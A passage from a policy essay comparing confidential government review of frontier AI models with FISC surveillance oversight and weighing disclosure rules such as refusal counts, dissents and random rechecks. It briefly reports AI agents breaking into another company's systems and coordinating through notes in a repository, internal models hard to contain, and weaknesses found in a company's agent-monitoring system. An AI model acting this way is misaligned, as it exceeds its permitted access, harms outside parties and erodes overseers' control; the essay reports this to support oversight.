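| White House accord | Depends on the standards due in January | Still unclear |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, through the company's own summaries | The company's safety framework, but not the summaries |
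| EU code of practice | Open to argument | Summaries in some cases |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only if the company gives access | Findings on some models |

### Whether anyone has used secret review as proof of safety

De Mooy described in August how a shield effect could start. Since the government can't force companies to hand over models under a voluntary program, it could reward those that do by letting them say that a model had "successfully completed the 30-day security review". Similarly, some smaller AI companies worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved" to open ones that the framework doesn't cover, according to Nolan.

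There is little evidence of companies using confidential review to legitimize their models. The nearest example is Google, which announced on July 21 that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, as Forlini (2026) reported. The announcement covered access, not the reviewers' conclusions. It might still reassure customers, as Clapper hoped in 2013 that the FISC's regular reviews would reassure the public. No developer or official seems to have cited the result of a secret review as proof that a model was safe. There is also no sign that Google's model got less scrutiny afterwards, though nobody has measured this.

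This restraint has several possible explanations. The order provides for nondisclosure rules, which may bind the companies as well as the government. The administration denies that it licenses AI, so issuing anything resembling a certificate would look odd. Companies also may not have needed the argument yet, whereas the surveillance agencies made theirs when a leak put them on the defensive.

The framework probably stops almost no harmful deployments of models that stay in-house, because companies do not have to submit them. If reviews of planned releases also made people less worried about internal use, that reassurance would then do harm with almost no benefit to offset it. A senator who heard that the government tests frontier models, for example, might not realize that it tests only those a company plans to release.

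### Public challenge since June

Anthropic and OpenAI had been dealing closely with the government over unreleased models since June, but they still faced public challenge. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported the company's warning that the investigation could change how it designs its models.

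Some of the summer's incidents began with internal use. OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers later traced the breach to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model struggled with their security tasks and began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. According to Nolan, the notes grew into something like a message board, where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. Outsiders became involved because the agents had attacked another company's computers. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might never have heard of it.

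The most direct challenge to internal deployment came from employees. On November 24, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

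Kokotajlo expected whistleblowers to look like traitors, but so far the companies have addressed the substance instead. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The government's review would not cover those models, because it begins with a planned release. A company may be less likely to release a model it considers more dangerous, so the review could miss the models that most need it.

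All this is strong evidence against the claim that secret review silences everyone, but weak evidence against the milder claim that it makes people ask fewer questions. Nobody can know how many hearings or lawsuits there would have been without the framework, and AI agents attacking real companies would have alarmed officials under any system. The review is also very new, whereas the FISC had existed for almost 35 years when the Supreme Court pointed to it in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*.

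Many of the challenges since June have also been about the secrecy itself. Protect Democracy sued to see the rules, Budd wrote about the missing reports, and Trahan objected to the choice of agencies. The administration has probably lost more trust than it has gained from the framework, and a company gains little by citing a review that so many people distrust. A more respected body, with independent members and a good record, would protect developers from criticism much better. The first six months of a badly regarded program can't show how the public would react to a well regarded one.

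The challengers relied on press reports, incidents that had already harmed outsiders, and what employees knew from their own work. None used anything the American reviewers had found. The public doesn't know whether reviewers found anything alarming in the models they tested this year, and any such finding has had no visible effect on public debate.

The auditors may provide a better test in 2027, because a company can give a clean audit letter to a worried customer or a Senate committee more easily than it can quote a classified benchmark to them.

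## Disclosure rules that could stop a secret body from vouching for what it reviews

A senator who receives a clean audit letter learns that somebody examined a company's controls, but not how thoroughly or what worried them. Disclosure rules could provide some of that information without revealing model weights, attack methods or test questions. The rules would have quite different effects, and some would improve a secret body's reviews while also making its approval more reassuring.

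The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 is the best available test of such rules. Congress passed it two years after the phone-records leak. It ended the bulk collection and was meant to make the FISC more open by requiring yearly counts of the court's decisions, the release of important opinions, and outside advocates who could question the government's case.

### Counts of refusals and conditions

The case against a cleared body assumes that outsiders hear about its approvals but not its doubts. If the body published counts, outsiders would at least know how often its reviewers refuse a plan or attach conditions. Under the 2015 law, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts must also name every outside advocate the FISC appoints and report how often the judges find an appointment inappropriate.

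Secrecy can keep even a simple count from the public. In its report for 2024, the office originally blacked out the number of Section 702 certifications the government had submitted, because the Justice Department said the number was classified. In June 2025 the executive branch decided that the number was not classified, and the office restored it. Withholding it had no clear benefit.

Approval rates also mislead, since applicants choose what to submit and "modified" can mean almost anything. A fixed list of outcomes would help with the vagueness. De Mooy proposes one for the government's review of AI models: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay while reviewers wait for more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. She would publish yearly totals, the number of models and the time each review took. A body overseeing internal use would also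 need to report which permissions it refused, because refusing to let a model launch training runs unsupervised matters more than trimming its access to a database.

### Releasing the reasons after a delay

Outsiders need reviewers' written reasons, not just counts, to judge whether the reviewers asked the right questions. The 2015 law required the executive branch to review for publication every FISC opinion containing a novel or significant interpretation of the law. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center thinks the results have been valuable. She writes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025) that the opinions have shown the public how some surveillance programs work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. For example, outsiders could read about the FISC's two refusals of early 2025 within about six months.

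The rule failed in a more important case. The court's March 2026 opinion on the agencies' search tools stayed secret through the debate over renewing Section 702, because the opinion criticized the conduct of the executive branch, which also controlled its release. The executive branch faced no penalty for missing the legal deadline in September.

De Mooy suggests penalties for an agency that fails to report. It would have to notify an inspector general or Congress and keep a public log of any extensions. If it kept failing to report, its authority would lapse until the legislature renewed it.

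A six-month delay would often be too long for AI, because the company might already have used the model to build a better one. A delay of weeks would keep the reasons relevant but give reviewers less time to remove anything dangerous.

Publishing reasons may also strengthen overseers inside the institution. Patel makes this point in a review of a book by Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Deeks argues that the opacity of AI and the secrecy of national security together defeat the usual overseers, including Congress, judges, inspectors general and government lawyers. She calls for "radical transparency" about how agencies intend to use AI. Patel adds that agencies would almost certainly have to involve their internal overseers in writing detailed disclosures, which would give those overseers more influence. Similarly, a safety team at an AI company that had to approve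 a public statement about an internal model could demand the evidence behind it. This argument is plausible but untested, and Patel warns that such explanations could turn out to be boilerplate, as bank orders partly did once regulators had to publish them.

### Someone to argue against approval

Appointing an official opponent to challenge the company's account would make reviewers less dependent on it. *Effective Oversight of Large-Scale Surveillance Activities*, by Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2021), recommends building adversarial "points of friction" into oversight to counter "case hardening", in which overseers gradually come to identify with the agencies they watch. The recommendation draws partly on workshops with intelligence officials and their overseers.

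In the FISC, the opponents are amici, who are cleared outside experts. The FISC and its appeals court appointed amici only seven times in 2024, involving five people, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The government submitted 352 applications that year, not counting Section 702 certifications. Most applications probably raise no new legal question, so the low number of appointments is not damning. The judges can also decide that an appointment is inappropriate, but they never did so that year.

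Congress rewrote the rules in April 2024, when it renewed Section 702. Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) sets out the changes:

- The court must appoint an amicus when it reviews Section 702 certifications, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay.
- Amici must, as far as practicable, have expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection.
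- Once it appoints an amicus for such a review, the court must normally rule within 60 days.
- The leaders of Congress and of its intelligence and judiciary committees may attend the court's hearings or send staff.

Elizabeth Goitein thinks the law made matters worse overall. In testimony to Congress, she objected that it limited the issues amici could address and tilted their selection towards former government personnel (Goitein, 2026). The 60-day limit would have required two earlier judges to declare the circumstances extraordinary to continue their reviews. Judge Bates needed five months to investigate the NSA's bundled messages in 2011, and Judge Collyer took about six months over the forbidden searches.

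Amici also cannot appeal. The Congressional Research Service explains that a person needs a personal injury to appeal in federal court, and an adviser has none. A 2023 draft bill would have let amici ask the court to refer legal questions to a higher court, which might have faced the same constitutional objection. This injury requirement, part of the rules on standing, limits federal courts, so Congress could avoid the problem in an AI oversight body by letting an advocate appeal to a second panel within an agency.

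The rules may change again. S. 4082, a 2026 Senate bill that has not become law, includes a section on appointing amici, according to the legislation tracker BillSponsor. Section 702 has expired, so the 2024 rule on certifications will have little to apply to unless Congress revives the program.

An advocate who works in secret improves the review without telling the public anything. She could also strengthen the shield effect, because "an official opponent tried to stop it and lost" is a more persuasive defense than "reviewers looked at it". In the earlier worked example, outsiders alone would stop 20 harmful deployments in 100, and the body's existence halved their effect. If the presence of an opponent left outsiders with only 30% of their effect, the body would have to catch about four more harmful deployments in 100 to make up for it. A good advocate might manage that, but she would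 have less to make up for if her arguments later became public.

### A right to publish a dissent

Senator Rockefeller could not make his objection public, so he sealed it in an envelope. If members of a cleared body could announce that they had dissented, a company that cited the body's approval would invite questions about the members who voted against it. The precedent is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose reports must include dissenting members' views.

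The announcement could be useful even if it contained only a name and a vote. Suppose a body has five members who judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of objecting to a harmful deployment and a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless one. A majority would refuse only about 16% of harmful deployments, but at least one member would object to about 83% of them. If 10% of proposals are harmful, outsiders who learned that at least one member had objected could put the chance of harm at about 29%, compared with about 2% if nobody had.

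Real members would do worse, because they would sit through the same company briefings and miss the same things. Once members are free to dissent, unanimous approval becomes strong evidence of safety, but agreeable members would often approve unanimously. Whoever can appoint or dismiss members therefore controls how useful the rule is. Dismissal may be the easier power to use, as in 2025, when removals left the privacy board without a quorum.

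Dissenters also need a way to indicate their reasons. If an agency had to clear each statement, it could stall until the deployment was no longer news. Members could instead choose from a short list of reasons agreed in advance, such as weak protection against theft or too little time to test. Journalists would then know what to ask about, and rivals would learn hardly anything.

### Forbidding companies to cite the review

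Legislators could forbid developers to present a confidential review as an endorsement. American securities law has had a similar rule since 1933. A company that sells shares to the public must first register them with a federal regulator, but it may not tell buyers that registration means the regulator has approved the shares. The prospectus must also state that registration does not mean approval.

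A notice for AI could state that reviewers had examined a model for theft and sabotage but had not considered whether the company should be automating its research. This would at least make it harder to forget how narrow the review was, as Schlanger worried people would in the NSA's case.

I would not expect much more from it, though, because companies are not the only ones who cite reviews. In 2013 the most prominent people to cite them were the Director of National Intelligence and the President, and a Supreme Court justice had done so a few months earlier. No advertising rule would apply to them. A flat ban on truthful statements could also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech, so a compulsory notice is probably safer. The experiments on diversity policies suggest another weakness, since participants gave companies credit for having a structure even though no one claimed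 that it worked.

### Re-examining approvals at random

A second team could recheck a random sample of approvals to find out whether the refusal rate was low because applicants were careful or because reviewers were lax. Congress adopted a version of this in 2024. The Justice Department must now review everyone targeted under Section 702 at least once a year to make sure that none are known to be Americans. Its inspector general, who reports to congressional committees, must audit a sample of those decisions.

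If the second team, which rechecks the body's reviews, also reports in secret, it only makes the body better at catching problems. Publishing the body's error rate would do more, because people would then know how likely an approval is to be wrong. A company could still cite an approval, but a senator could reply that the reviewers had missed something serious in, say, 4% of rechecked cases.

Murray and colleagues add two useful conditions. They want the people who authorize surveillance to be clearly separate from those who supervise it afterwards, and they don't want anyone to excuse a weak authorization by saying that supervision will catch the mistakes. The second condition is especially important for AI because a team that finds a planted flaw three months late can correct the reviewers' record, but the model may already have trained its successor.

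### Expiry unless the legislature renews

A fixed end date forces legislators to reconsider a law, even if the oversight body has reassured them in the meantime. Congress has put one in every version of Section 702, and most changes to the law have come at renewal. The NSA stopped "about" collection in 2017 under pressure from Judge Collyer, but the law still let the government restart it after notifying Congress. The 2024 renewal removed that option.

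Section 702 finally expired on June 12, 2026, but orders already in force continue until they run out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). Surveillance that the court approved in March 2026 can therefore go on for up to a year after that approval. Six days before the expiry, two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to find other ways of collecting the intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order.

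By November, supporters of the program were trying to bring it back before the newly elected Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Baratta expected the incoming Democratic majority to reform the program. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that privacy advocates accused Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner of ignoring the voters. If the plan succeeds, Congress will renew the law without a public version of the court's latest criticism of it.

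This rule would be easy to misapply to AI. Section 702 lets agencies spy, so they lose a power if it expires. If an AI oversight body expired, developers would go on using their models without it, and the companies with the most to hide would be glad. The expiry has to apply to something the companies want. It could end their permission to use the most capable models in-house, or it could end the secrecy, so that past findings became public unless Congress voted to keep them confidential.

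### What the AI proposals would publish

De Mooy asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about the government's framework for testing unreleased models:

1. What makes a model subject to review?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides which organizations get early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it disagrees with a decision?
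5. What will the public be told, and when?

She accepts that technical findings should stay classified, but argues that the existence, length and outcome of a review should not be. She cites export controls as a precedent, since the government has long published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that trigger them while keeping its assessment methods secret.

Most of her questions are about protecting developers from arbitrary officials, which is a fair concern after the events of the summer. But one of her answers might help a company reassure people. If a review runs out of time, she would let the release go ahead unless officials invoked a specific legal power. The company could then say, accurately, that the government had its 30 days and raised no formal objection, even if the reviewers were only halfway through.

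*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that advises on science policy, focuses on who does the checking. Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access.

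Independent assessors would probably improve the tests, and published criteria would let outsiders challenge the choice of partners. But the Federation wants to repair the framework's credibility, and the more credible a secret verdict is, the more it protects what was reviewed from criticism. The proposal would be safer with a rule requiring the assessors' disagreements with the NSA to be published.

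Neither proposal deals mainly with models that a company keeps for itself. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, start there. They sort what a developer should disclose into four categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability, and how far internal models exceed public ones |
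| Usage | The tasks models do, how long they run without human steering, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safety measures | How the company monitors its models, and whether it has tried to fool the monitors |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and what happens after alarming behavior |

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators or trusted outside testers would get the sensitive details. Outsiders could then ask their own questions instead of depending on what a secret body chose to raise. For example, if the share of training changes under human review fell from 80% to 20% in a year, people without a security clearance could ask why.

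Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports, but they describe evidence that testers with access can find problems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. Both arrangements depended on the companies' consent, but they show that outsiders can examine internal models and publish something about them.

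### Examiners who live at the company

Some recent proposals would put inspectors inside the developers permanently. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November that names no author or sponsor, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months, along with the safeguards each level requires. Federal examiners inside the leading companies would have full access to facilities and models to check those safeguards during development. In defense work, companies that knowingly concealed serious risks could face civil penalties.

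The paper proposes making the standard public but includes nothing about publishing the examiners' findings, so outsiders would not know whether a company had met it.

*The Frontier Scenario*, by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, illustrates this with a fictional company, Unicorn AI, which must notify the government 45 days before using a new model in-house. Federal testers find that the model is better at hacking than the company's own tests had suggested. The lead examiner sends a letter, the company pauses internal use and adds safeguards, and the dispute "never becomes public". The public gets the company's safety framework and a combined report on all covered developers, but no separate report on Unicorn.

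In this story, the system works because the company's published promises require it to pause. The same privacy would have hidden nine months of arguing by a company, much as it hid supervisors' findings at Silicon Valley Bank. Examiners based at a company are especially prone to case hardening, so they need more outside scrutiny than visiting examiners do.

Research groups that want similar access have been firmer about publication. In September 2026 the chief executives of leading AI companies committed to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends that these evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least quarterly and have a clear route for raising alarms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they test developers' specific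 safety claims and report the results publicly. For a claim such as "our monitors catch an agent that tries to copy its own weights", evaluators can publish whether it held up without explaining how they tested it.

Congress may soon have to choose between these approaches. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills that would create a Commerce Department evaluator with the power to block dangerous models.

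### Leaks, candor and misleading counts

Developers have reasonable objections to disclosure. Charnock and colleagues note that rivals could infer from the share of computing power a company devotes to internal models that a new training run had begun, and might speed up in response. Details of safeguards could help thieves, or help a misaligned model evade its monitors. Charnock and colleagues would release sensitive facts late, in rounded form, or only to regulators. Most of the rules above require less sensitive disclosures. A vote, a refusal or an error rate reveals little about how a model works, and Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes much more.

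Candor is harder to protect because companies may examine themselves less closely if they have to publish what they find. Charnock and colleagues take this worry from METR, and suggest that outside reviewers could keep some findings confidential to make developers less wary. One compromise is to keep private what a company volunteers and publish what reviewers discover, along with any failure to fix it. This would also make admitting a problem more attractive than hiding it, provided that hiding it carries a real penalty.

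Publishing the number of refusals raises a different problem, because the industry has so few companies that a count can identify one. If a body reports one refusal in a quarter when one developer is known to have just postponed a project, readers can infer which company was refused. Combining figures across several years or companies would hide its identity again, but legislators would then not know which company to call to a hearing. A legislature that wants to preserve public challenge would have to accept that some refusals will embarrass the companies that receive them.
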